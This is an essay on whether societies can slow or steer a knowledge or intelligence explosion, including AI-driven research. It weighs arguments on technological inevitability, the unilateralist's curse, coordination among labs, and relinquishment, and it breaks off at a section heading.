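# Can Humanity Control the Pace of a Knowledge Explosion, or Must It Adapt?

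## What a knowledge explosion is and what controlling it would mean

A knowledge explosion is growth of knowledge that speeds up because each gain makes further gains easier. By the 1960s, people were using the phrase to describe human science and its growing number of journals and papers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce research results too, and people disagree about whether anyone can control how fast those results arrive or whether societies can only adapt.

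The clearest recent example is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A complete computer-checked proof came with 42% of the results, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*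 (Williams, 2026), Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, rather than as an ordinary paper. By the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that only a few years earlier people were mocking such models for failing to multiply numbers.

Mathematicians responded to the October release within days. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens expected mathematics as a research discipline to undergo "a massive transformation". The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) answered that the group did not speak for the field, but he too wanted mathematicians to press the AI companies,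 above all on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability rises without stopping it for good.

### The feedback loop

People use knowledge to build tools, which help them gain more knowledge. Understanding how glass bends light let people build microscopes, which they used to discover bacteria. Logic and electronics led to the computer, which made AI possible, and AI now proves theorems that later programs and machines may use.

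Phil Tanny, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, writes that the more knowledge a society has, the faster it adds to it. The writer Jason Crawford replied that knowledge is only one of many self-reinforcing drivers of growth. He argued that if people kept all their knowledge but lost their wealth, infrastructure and institutions, growth would slow sharply. This matters for controlling the pace, because a government can tax, license or withhold money and machinery far more easily than ideas.

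The word "explosion" also covers two kinds of growth. In the first, the stock of knowledge doubles at a fixed interval, such as every fifteen years, so each year adds more than the year before. In the second, new knowledge also makes research more productive, so the doubling time can shrink. Researchers who studied twentieth-century science mostly described the first kind, while the present worry about AI is that it will bring the second.

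### A short history of the idea

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price measured the steady kind. According to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), he found in 1961 that the number of journals had been doubling every fifteen years, and he named the pattern the "law of exponential increase". Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, traced it to "the ability of old science to breed new": the average paper is cited about once a year, and a new paper contains about twelve citations. He also thought the richest countries had been approaching a ceiling since about 1950, as they ran short of people and money for science.

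People at the time worried mostly about a glut of information. One projection in the Infostory account was that Yale's library would hold about 200 million volumes by 2040 and need more than six thousand cataloguers to keep up with new arrivals. The Harvard Crimson's *Asimov Suggests Science of Data* (1964) reported a Boston speech in which the biochemist and novelist Isaac Asimov said, "The greatest danger to scientific advance is scientific advance," and blamed an "information explosion". Sweeney (1966) published the proceedings of a Boston College colloquium as *The knowledge explosion: liberation and limitation*.

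The statistician I. J. Good had meanwhile described a narrower and faster process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He did not expect to be able to predict what would happen after that, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" An ultraintelligent machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, so machine ability grows faster and faster. The purest form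 of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor with little or no human work.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His best-known conclusion is that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, but the passage in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* shows that he made this conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

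The argument has a gap between its last two steps, because a machine that can design a better machine does not guarantee an accelerating series of them. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, spells out the chain that Good needs, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, describes how the chain could lose speed. A first generation of AI researchers might build a second that performs twice as well, the second might build a third that performs only one and a half times as well, and so on, so that progress slows from the start. The paper gives roughly even odds that improvement in software alone would accelerate.

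Other writers distinguished the wide idea from the narrow one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, recalls that John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

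In *The Knowledge Explosion*, an essay on the website The Philosophy Forum, Jake (2018) returned to the broad idea and added a new worry. He argued that a "more is better" attitude to knowledge had become dangerous because knowledge "feeds back upon itself" and gives people ever larger powers faster than they learn to manage them. His main example was nuclear weapons, and AI was one of several others.

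Forethought's 2025 paper, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, joins these two lines of thought. It distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a technology explosion, which is a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, and from an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories with little human labour. The distinction is useful because different things hold each process back. Software research needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Drug development needs human trials, and an industrial explosion needs cheap, dextrous robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and high-energy physics much less. They also estimate that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade even if self-improving software never took off, so a technology explosion does not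 strictly require Good's loop.

### Knowledge or technology

A poster named Doug, who said he was an academic philosopher, raised the main conceptual objection in the thread below Jake's essay. He wrote that the thesis was about knowledge but the discussion was about technology. Learning the next digit of pi, or more about the oceans or the experience of animals, endangers nobody. Doug also distinguished knowing how to make a nuclear bomb from making one, although he granted that once people have such knowledge, someone will try to apply it. He thought that some dangers, such as climate change, call for more knowledge.

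Jake replied that people divide knowledge into neat categories that don't match reality, and that harmless-looking mathematics is part of what makes nuclear weapons possible. Another poster, ChatteringMonkey, emphasized the gap between theory and working technology. He pointed out that turning one into the other is very expensive, costing billions of dollars for the atomic bomb, and that nobody can tell at the moment of discovery which theory will lead to a weapon. He had fewer objections to restricting technologies with obvious, enormous risks.

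Doug seems right about where the harm comes from, and Jake is right that nobody can sort safe from unsafe knowledge by subject. The October mathematics fits both positions. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he also insisted that mathematical progress eventually advances science and technology. A government or a funder can act in the gap between discovery and use, though that gap may narrow if people leave it to AI models to understand and apply new results as well as discover them.

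A knowledge explosion concerns the stock of knowledge that a whole society, including its machines, can draw on. The dispute over control concerns the part of that stock that gives people or machines new powers. One poster, Marcus de Brun, denied that there was an explosion. He argued that two hundred years ago an average man could build his own house, grow his food and treat his ills with herbs, and that technology has since taken that knowledge away. This may well be true of individuals, but it doesn't address what society as a whole can draw on.

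Another question is whether control should target AI or the knowledge explosion as a whole. Tanny compares focusing on AI to mopping up puddles while the roof leaks, since the next dangerous technology will come from the same source. Evan Murphy replied that AI is a special case because it multiplies the knowledge explosion itself. If Murphy is right, anyone who could limit AI would have some control over much of the feedback loop, though not all of it.

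### Four senses of control

Pace is how much new knowledge or capability arrives per unit of time. It is distinct from the direction of research and from its final extent, since a slower explosion can end in the same place. Pace matters only relative to the speed of other processes. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. Problems arise when technology accelerates but human thought, learning and institutions do not.

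People who speak of controlling the pace may have any of four aims. Stopping means ending a line of research for good. When Jake asked for cases in which scientists as a whole had agreed not to learn something, ChatteringMonkey could offer only his own country's refusal to fund research with direct military applications. That refusal limits funding in one country, and others can still pay for the same research elsewhere. A pause halts some kind of AI development for a set time or until developers meet a condition.

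Slowing the work means continuing it at a lower speed, which requires a way to measure speed. For AI, possible measures include the compute used to train a model and perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. A limit on the training compute for each model would not by itself limit how many models a company runs or what it asks them to discover.

A society can also set conditions for each step. Tanny proposes that people create no new technology that threatens civilisation until they have credibly made the last one safe. Research funders already do something milder when they send proposals to an ethics board. How much such a rule slows developers depends on how hard it is to show safety, from hardly at all when this is easy to an effective ban when nobody can do it.

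Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This changes the order in which technologies arrive but may not change the overall pace. Stephen McAleese raised the idea in an exchange with Tanny, but added that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so delaying it might leave people exposed for longer to dangers from synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Those who want to change the order must first agree on which technologies are protective and which are dangerous.

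McAleese also raised an obstacle called the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. This affects stopping, slowing and setting conditions, each of which fails if a single capable developer goes ahead. It affects speeding up protective technology less, since nobody needs a rival's consent to build a defence. Rivals who do agree to hold back need verification, a way to check that everyone is keeping the agreement.

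### Adaptation and migration

Adaptation means changing institutions, defences, skills or people so that a given pace does less harm, while leaving the pace as it is. Mathematicians who rebuild their discipline around machine-made proofs are adapting, and so is a government that rewrites its procedures to decide faster. Jake uses the word to mean nearly the opposite. When he writes that humanity must adapt to the knowledge explosion, he means that people must learn to refuse some knowledge, which is a form of control.

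Migration means moving people out of reach of the change, to another place, a separate community or another kind of body. It alters neither the pace of that change nor the society living with it. Jake argues for slowing down by citing the Amish, North American religious communities that have accepted some modern technology and declined the rest, as evidence that such choices are available and do not end in catastrophe. Their example more directly supports migration, since the Amish did not slow anyone else down.

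### Three claims that people run together

Objections to control come in three forms, and each calls for different evidence. The most sweeping is that nobody can change the pace at all. It rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mostly follows. Jake conceded that knowledge might be "a force of nature that will take us where ever it will". One clear case of people deliberately changing how fast a technology developed would refute the strict form of this claim.

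A more modest objection is that people can change the pace, but not by enough. ChatteringMonkey argued that without a world government, one country's discovery can't be contained, so each country does better to continue whatever the others do. Whether this objection holds depends on how much delay people need, how much they can get, and how long it would last, so one past success isn't enough to refute it.

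Another claim is that people can change the pace but should not. Good's opening sentence belongs here, as does Doug's point that knowledge may be the best way out of present dangers. This claim depends on whether the benefits lost through delay outweigh the harms avoided, which is partly a question of values. Evidence that control is feasible is therefore irrelevant to it.

On a single day of the 2018 thread, ChatteringMonkey said that he did not generally want to prevent research, that preventing it would not work, and that humanity has little control over its direction anyway. The first two statements are consistent, but the third, if he meant it strictly, would make them unnecessary, because nobody needs a reason not to do something impossible. Jake's replies also blurred the question of whether control is desirable with the question of whether it is possible. When told that limits would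 fail, he answered that a failure to limit knowledge would be disastrous, which may be true but does not make the limits any more workable.

These disagreements have led to five views. The first is that control is impossible. The second is that humanity must attempt it because the alternative is worse, and the third, a narrower view, is that AI developers can agree on speed limits. The fourth is that society should adapt instead, and the fifth is that some people should move out of reach. Their supporters disagree on four questions of fact: whether the growth depends on inputs that someone can limit, whether humanity has slowed a technology before, whether rivals can agree to slow down and check on each other, and whether people and institutions can keep up.

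## The case that the pace cannot be controlled

People who think control is impossible often move between the claim that somebody will eventually make a given discovery, whatever anyone else does, and the claim that nobody can change when it happens. A discovery might be certain to happen and its timing could still change, just as doctors often postpone death although they cannot abolish it. Most arguments for inevitability support only the first claim, but only the second rules out control of the pace.

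### Autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul believed that technology was progressing "almost without decisive intervention by man" (quoted in McHale, 1972, *Man Plus*). He thought that people still make choices, but that once one method proves more efficient than the rest, they adopt it more or less automatically. A long series of sensible choices can therefore produce an outcome that nobody chose. If he was right, replacing the people in charge would change little.

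McHale accepted much of this. He thought technology had developed with about as little conscious control as the human thumb. But he suggested that people could gain such control only once communications and trade had linked the whole world, which was then happening for the first time. He pointed to the international bodies that allocate radio frequencies and track epidemics. His suggestion was a hypothesis, and those bodies manage the use of existing technologies, not the arrival of new ones. Still, Ellul was describing the past, which cannot settle whether people could build controls they have never had.

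The economist Heilbroner (1967) argued for a more careful determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* He thought that technology follows a fixed sequence, in which no society reaches the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before it has mastered electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Second, technology makes no sudden leaps. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. Third, scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years.

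He saw two constraints behind the sequence. People cannot build what they do not understand, and they also need the industry to build it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required large, accurately cast iron cylinders. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Other industries also have to adapt, which takes specialised labour and a great deal of capital.

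Heilbroner called this only a plausible case, and he denied that it let anyone draw up "future timetables" of discovery. In one of his own examples, inventors in France and then in England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system took root in neither country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guilds. Technologies can therefore appear in a fixed order but at very different speeds. Governments can also tax or redirect capital, whose slow accumulation he treated as a limit on what an age can build.

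Heilbroner thought that determinism described a particular period, in which markets and science had released technical change while the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". On this reading, technology feels out of control because people have not yet built the institutions to control it, and he expected the problem to last until they did.

Some historians doubt that even the sequence is so fixed. *Technological inevitability* (2008), an essay on their work, discusses William Cronon's history of Chicago, where merchants handled the grain trade with elevators and a futures market although other arrangements would have worked roughly as well. It also cites Thomas Hughes, who showed that engineers could have turned the same discoveries about electricity into several different machines. These cases are good evidence that people can influence the form of a technology but weaker evidence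 that they can influence its pace, since a country that chooses between two kinds of power grid gets electricity either way.

The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He agreed that people lose control of their technologies, but traced this to their own conduct. He argued that societies adopt large technical systems without asking what those systems will require of them, then adjust their aims to suit the means they have, a process he called reverse adaptation. If he is right, the loss of control is a political failure that people could in principle repair, though this becomes harder once millions depend on the system.

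### Simultaneous discovery

The best evidence for inevitability is the multiple, a discovery that several people make independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 of them. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimed inventors of the steamboat and at least six of the electric railway. Since railways and electric motors already existed, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

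Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the same point with more recent cases in *The future of AI is already written*. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Stopping one inventor changes almost nothing when others are about to make the same discovery.

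The sociologist Robert Merton qualified this claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). If funders cut the number of scientists working on a problem far enough, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

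Suppose that ten teams are working on a problem and that each has an independent 10% chance of solving it in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 65%. Removing one team lowers it only to 61%, which supports the determinist's point that losing one team makes little difference. But with only two teams left, the chance is 19%, and the average wait rises from about a year and a half to more than five years. Multiples show that individual discoverers are replaceable, but not that a discovery would come just as soon if most of them stopped.

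Merton applied similar reasoning to genius, arguing that other scientists would eventually have rediscovered what a genius found, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. A great scientist therefore makes discoveries happen sooner but is not essential to them in the long run. Merton also noted that scientists often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, so a discovery may take years to have any effect even after publication.

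A company that can produce mathematical results as cheaply as OpenAI did in October 2026 can put many more AI "investigators" on a problem than any university can. The pace of research then depends less on whether a single human researcher withdraws and more on access to computing power.

### The technological completion conjecture

The clearest statement of the claim about eventual discovery is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that as long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A basic capability is something like being able to fly, rather than a particular aircraft. The conjecture allows people to reach the same capability by different routes, so the historians' objection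 does not refute it.

Bostrom also argued that neglecting a technology would not prevent it permanently, because researchers may reach the same capability indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. He thought the conjecture could fail if a technology were physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of work, or if people were able to develop it but never did.

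A collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide end to research would remove the condition, but a ban on one technology would not. While the condition holds, the conjecture sets no deadline, so it is consistent with a capability arriving next year or in a thousand years. Bostrom accepted that funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time or never. He added that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

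His account of how neglected routes get easier is the useful part for anyone who wants to slow a technology. A ban that covers a few expensive laboratories today may have to cover thousands of cheap ones later if neighbouring fields keep advancing. This is a reason to expect restraint to weaken over time and to use the delay it provides, but it doesn't show that restraint provides no delay.

### The unilateralist's curse

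The unilateralist's curse is directly relevant to when a step is taken, because it concerns whether a decision to wait will hold. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model it with actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each actor estimates, with random error, whether a step would do good or harm.

In the paper's main example, the true value of the step is −1, and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is already about 50%, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

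If each of N actors has an independent probability p of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose each of ten AI labs has a 5% chance of taking a dangerous step. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With fifty labs, it is about 92%. The chance also grows over time. If ten labs face the decision afresh every year, they make fifty decisions in five years, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is again about 92%.

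A shared rule changes the result completely. The figures below keep the 5% chance for each lab and change only who decides.

| Who decides | Chance that a lab goes ahead, 10 labs | Chance with 50 labs |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab for itself | 40% | 92% |
| One lab, chosen in advance, for all of them | 5% | 5% |
| A binding majority vote | about 0.0003% | practically zero |
| Each lab for itself, but all except one have promised to hold back | 5% | 5% |

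The last row suggests that an agreement could do much good without covering everyone, but it assumes that the lab outside the agreement is an average one. The lab that refuses to sign is probably the one most eager to go ahead, and its chance of doing so may be far above 5%. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case, in which four of five countries agree to vote on a plan to alter the climate, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to proceed whatever the result.

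The other large assumption is that labs decide independently, so knowing one lab's decision would not help anyone predict another's. But labs read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and test similar models, so their mistakes overlap. If they overlapped completely, ten labs would all go ahead or all hold back, and the risk would fall to 5%, the same as for one lab. Competition raises the risk, because a lab that expects a rival to go ahead has more reason to go first.

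Actors can also learn from one another's restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, considers actors who notice that others could have taken the step but have not, which is some evidence that the others judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a rational actor should be without communication. In one version of their model, where the actors share the same prior expectations, each should proceed only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. But they doubt that real people could do such calculations, and prefer simpler rules such as deferring to the law or to a vote.

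Bostrom and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies when any one actor can block something, and a sceptic can use this result to argue that a treaty to slow AI may fail. If the treaty needs every country's signature, the country with the most pessimistic view of it decides for all, and even a good agreement may be blocked. A treaty that takes effect once a large majority of countries has signed avoids this problem.

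*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the different objection that acting without general consent has mostly benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues had already discussed this possibility, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. They replied that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. The objection is serious, but it concerns whether people should restrain each other rather than whether they can.

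### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described a timing problem in regulating technology. Early in a technology's life, regulators could change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

AI makes both halves of this dilemma worse. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and companies build products on a new model within weeks. As an example of the second half, the writer and entrepreneur Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that companies have the strongest reason to build AI that assists workers while ordinary people still have money to spend on it. If automation first puts enough of them out of work, that market may shrink and assistive AI may never become competitive.

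Yet Collingridge's dilemma need not leave regulators with nothing to do, because changing an established technology is expensive but still possible. Collingridge himself recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later. Slowing down also gives people more time to learn about a technology before they depend on it. The dilemma is a strong objection to the hope that somebody will steer a fast explosion skilfully as it happens, but a much weaker objection to slowing the explosion, since the damage it describes grows with speed.

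### The claim that full automation is inevitable

Barnett and two colleagues combine several of these ideas and apply them to AI. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all jobs. They write that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, even if people put barriers in its way.

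Barnett and colleagues' main prediction is that AI will replace workers entirely. For example, if cleaners get better vacuums, every room still needs a cleaner, but a thousand robots that clean on their own can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The authors think the same is true of almost every job, and that any company or country that insists on keeping people in the process will therefore fall behind.

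They also answer the obvious counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and could give up human cloning because it would take decades or longer to yield a real advantage. In their view, the true test is whether countries can restrict a technology that has no substitute and brings large gains quickly. They cite nuclear weapons as one such technology and expect AI to be another.

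However, they concede a great deal about pace. They say that barriers can "delay the inevitable", and that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. They even describe the remaining choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, which would make no sense if its date were fixed. Somebody who wants ten more years to prepare could accept the whole comparison with the stream and still try to delay automation.

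Barnett and colleagues' remaining claim is that any delay would be short. Their best evidence is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after they estimate that enough computing power for it became available. This suggests that developers move fast once they have what they need. But the computing power existed because people had paid for the chips, and Barnett and colleagues do not estimate how long a delay could last if people stopped paying.

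Drago disputes the essay's historical argument. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and the Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long but had no carts. Romans made a concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. He is right that societies do not always adopt what they can build. But the Aztecs had no neighbour with carts to compete against, while every AI developer today has rivals.

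His stronger objection is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If a technology fails to appear, the theory's defenders can say either that the technology offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. Barnett and colleagues say both about cloning, and they give no date after which its continued absence would count against the theory.

Drago also argues that people have repeatedly changed when technologies arrived. Governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States reached the Moon long before ordinary markets would have paid for the trip. Decisions that did not maximise profit also contributed to AI, such as Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the donations that started OpenAI. These examples all involve speeding up, which is easier than slowing down because it takes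 only one willing funder, but they refute the idea that arrival dates are fixed. If money brought a technology forward, withholding that money would have delayed it, unless someone else supplied it.

The rest of the Mechanize essay is accelerationist, meaning it favours speeding up technological change. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring great wealth and cures that could extend billions of lives, and conclude that delay would be a mistake. This is an argument against wanting control. They end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

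### Belief in inevitability

Critics seized on that invitation. Drago says Mechanize needs people to think automation is inevitable because it is recruiting in a field where talent is scarce. He compares its founders to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging workers to revolt, and to John Calvin, who preached predestination but still tried to convert people. He argues that if they truly believed their cause was inevitable, they would not need to do anything.

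This goes too far, because a person can be sure that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner, as the founders of Mechanize say they do. But wanting it sooner only makes sense if people can change the date, so the comparison still weakens any claim that they cannot.

The belief can also help make itself true. An engineer who thinks somebody else will build a system anyway sees little point in refusing to build it, and a lab director who thinks the same sees little point in waiting. Each may be right that a single refusal would have little effect, but if all of them refused, they could cause a long delay. In the earlier example, ten labs each had a 5% chance of taking a dangerous step. If expecting the others to move raises that to 10%, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 40% to 65%, even without a new discovery or a change in the technology. At 20%, it reaches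 89%. Giving up the belief would remove one reason for haste, though profit and rivalry would still push labs forward.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on such an expectation, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that German scientists were already working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

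## The case that control must be attempted

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but the weapon it produced still exists. Some writers consider this reason enough to try to control the pace of knowledge, however poor the chances of success. Jake's 2018 essay gives the broadest version of their argument, and Phil Tanny's later *Our Relationship With Knowledge* repeats most of it word for word.

### The assembly line

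People have usually coped with new powers by trial and error. They invent something, misuse it, suffer for it and do better next time. Jake points out that this works only while enough survives each mistake for people to start again. The armies of the Second World War used conventional explosives without restraint, and Europe recovered because such explosives are too weak to end a civilisation. It might not recover from a war fought with hydrogen bombs. He concludes that the ordinary weighing of benefits against harms fails here, because a collapse would destroy the benefits of knowledge even if they were a thousand times larger than the harms.

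People also have to manage such a power every day for as long as it exists. Jake quotes a New Yorker account of the night of 3 June 1980, when American military computers reported a Soviet attack. An aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him 220 missiles were on their way, then called back to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to recommend a counterattack when a third call told him it was a false alarm. A 46-cent chip had failed. Deterrence may discourage a deliberate attack, but it doesn't prevent this kind of error.

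Jake then argues that new powers will be larger, more numerous and faster to arrive than the old ones, while human judgement hardly improves. He writes that it is one thing to manage nuclear weapons for 70 years and another to manage them for ever, or to manage 23 such powers at once. His evidence about judgement is thin, and a poster named Nathan asked him for studies. Another poster, Bitter Crank, gave a better example than any in the essay. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture that bacteria would become resistant if people took too little of it. Farmers nevertheless fed antibiotics to livestock to speed their growth, and doctors prescribed them for colds.

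Tanny compares the growth of knowledge to an assembly line. He argues that abolishing nuclear weapons would only delay the danger, because the process that produced them would produce other equally dangerous things. People should therefore manage the process as well as its products. He does not want them to reject knowledge. He compares it to food, saying that people who lived near starvation were right to eat all they could, but people with plenty of food have to refuse some of it.

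ChatteringMonkey, who had doubted that limits would work, agreed that human power needs limits but thought this too vague to be useful. Parents let their children have water pistols but not machine guns, and limiting knowledge likewise requires someone to say which knowledge is too dangerous. On LessWrong, Duncan Sabien told Tanny that most people there who write about AI risk already see the assembly line as the root problem, or an equally important one. They work on AI because they think it is the most dangerous product now coming off the line.

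### Tanny's rule

Tanny's one concrete proposal is that people should make the last dangerous technology safe before they create another. He says this means ending all funding for AI, synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology until humanity has freed itself from the nuclear threat. Similarly, a parent might ask a teenager who wants a car to show first that he can ride a moped without crashing.

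The rule usefully puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But nobody knows how to make nuclear weapons safe, so the rule amounts to an indefinite ban on several other technologies, including some that might reduce the danger. It also allows AI research only after disarmament, which AI researchers cannot bring about.

When Stephen McAleese objected that every capable actor would have to agree, Tanny called this "a huge obstacle". He added that discussions of the subject almost never get past the obstacles, and that overcoming them "isn't optional". He has no plan for overcoming them, but he thinks a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with the carnage on every television, might change what people are willing to accept. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that humanity can no longer rely on learning from catastrophe. The disaster would have to be large enough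 to change minds but still leave people able to act.

### Adding up the risk

Neither essay quantifies the danger, but a simple calculation shows how it grows with the number of powers. Suppose each power has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year. With n powers, the chance of getting through T years without a disaster is 0.999^(n × T). Over a century, that is about 90% with one power, 61% with five, 13.5% with twenty and 10% with Jake's 23.

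How quickly such powers arrive also matters. If a century begins with one and another arrives every ten years, the chance of getting through the century is 58%. If another arrives every five years, the chance is 35%.

Nobody has measured the 0.1%, and real risks are not independent, since one war could involve several weapons and one defence might protect against more than one of them. A more serious problem is the assumption that the yearly risk never falls. Even a tiny risk makes disaster certain in the long run if it stays constant, but people may get better at handling a technology. If the risk from each power starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% of its current value every year, the yearly risks for that power add up to only 5% (0.1% divided by 0.02), even over an unlimited future.

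| Number of powers | Chance of surviving 100 years, constant risk | Chance of surviving for ever, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 61% | 78% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 37% |

Total risk therefore stays bounded if the yearly risks fall fast enough. This answers the claim that managing any one power for ever is hopeless, but it does not fully answer the point about the assembly line. Each new power in the example adds another 5% risk, and fourteen of them would reduce the chance of survival to about half. An endless supply of new powers is fatal unless later ones are safer than earlier ones. Slowing the supply only postpones the same disasters unless people use the time to make the next power safer from the start.

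### Relinquishment

In an essay in Wired (2000), the software designer Bill Joy reached a similar conclusion by considering particular technologies. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, but Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need little more than knowledge. He also feared that their products could copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack might spread without limit.

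Joy considered building shields against each danger and rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He saw only one realistic choice, relinquishment, which means not developing technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning was that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that develops them creates a threat to itself.

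Joy admitted that his own case was harder, because companies want these technologies for ordinary commercial reasons. Inspectors would have to look inside private laboratories and computer networks, which would somewhat weaken privacy and the protection of trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas had argued for such restraint on ethical grounds in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wrote that older moral rules dealt with the effects of actions on people nearby, whereas modern technology can affect whether there are any people in the distant future. He therefore proposed a new rule that the effects of people's actions should be compatible with the continuation of genuine human life. Where the stakes are this high, he thought, people should give more weight to a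 prediction of disaster than to a prediction of benefit. This principle is persuasive when doing nothing is safe, but it gives much less guidance when holding back also risks disaster, as critics of delay say it does.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

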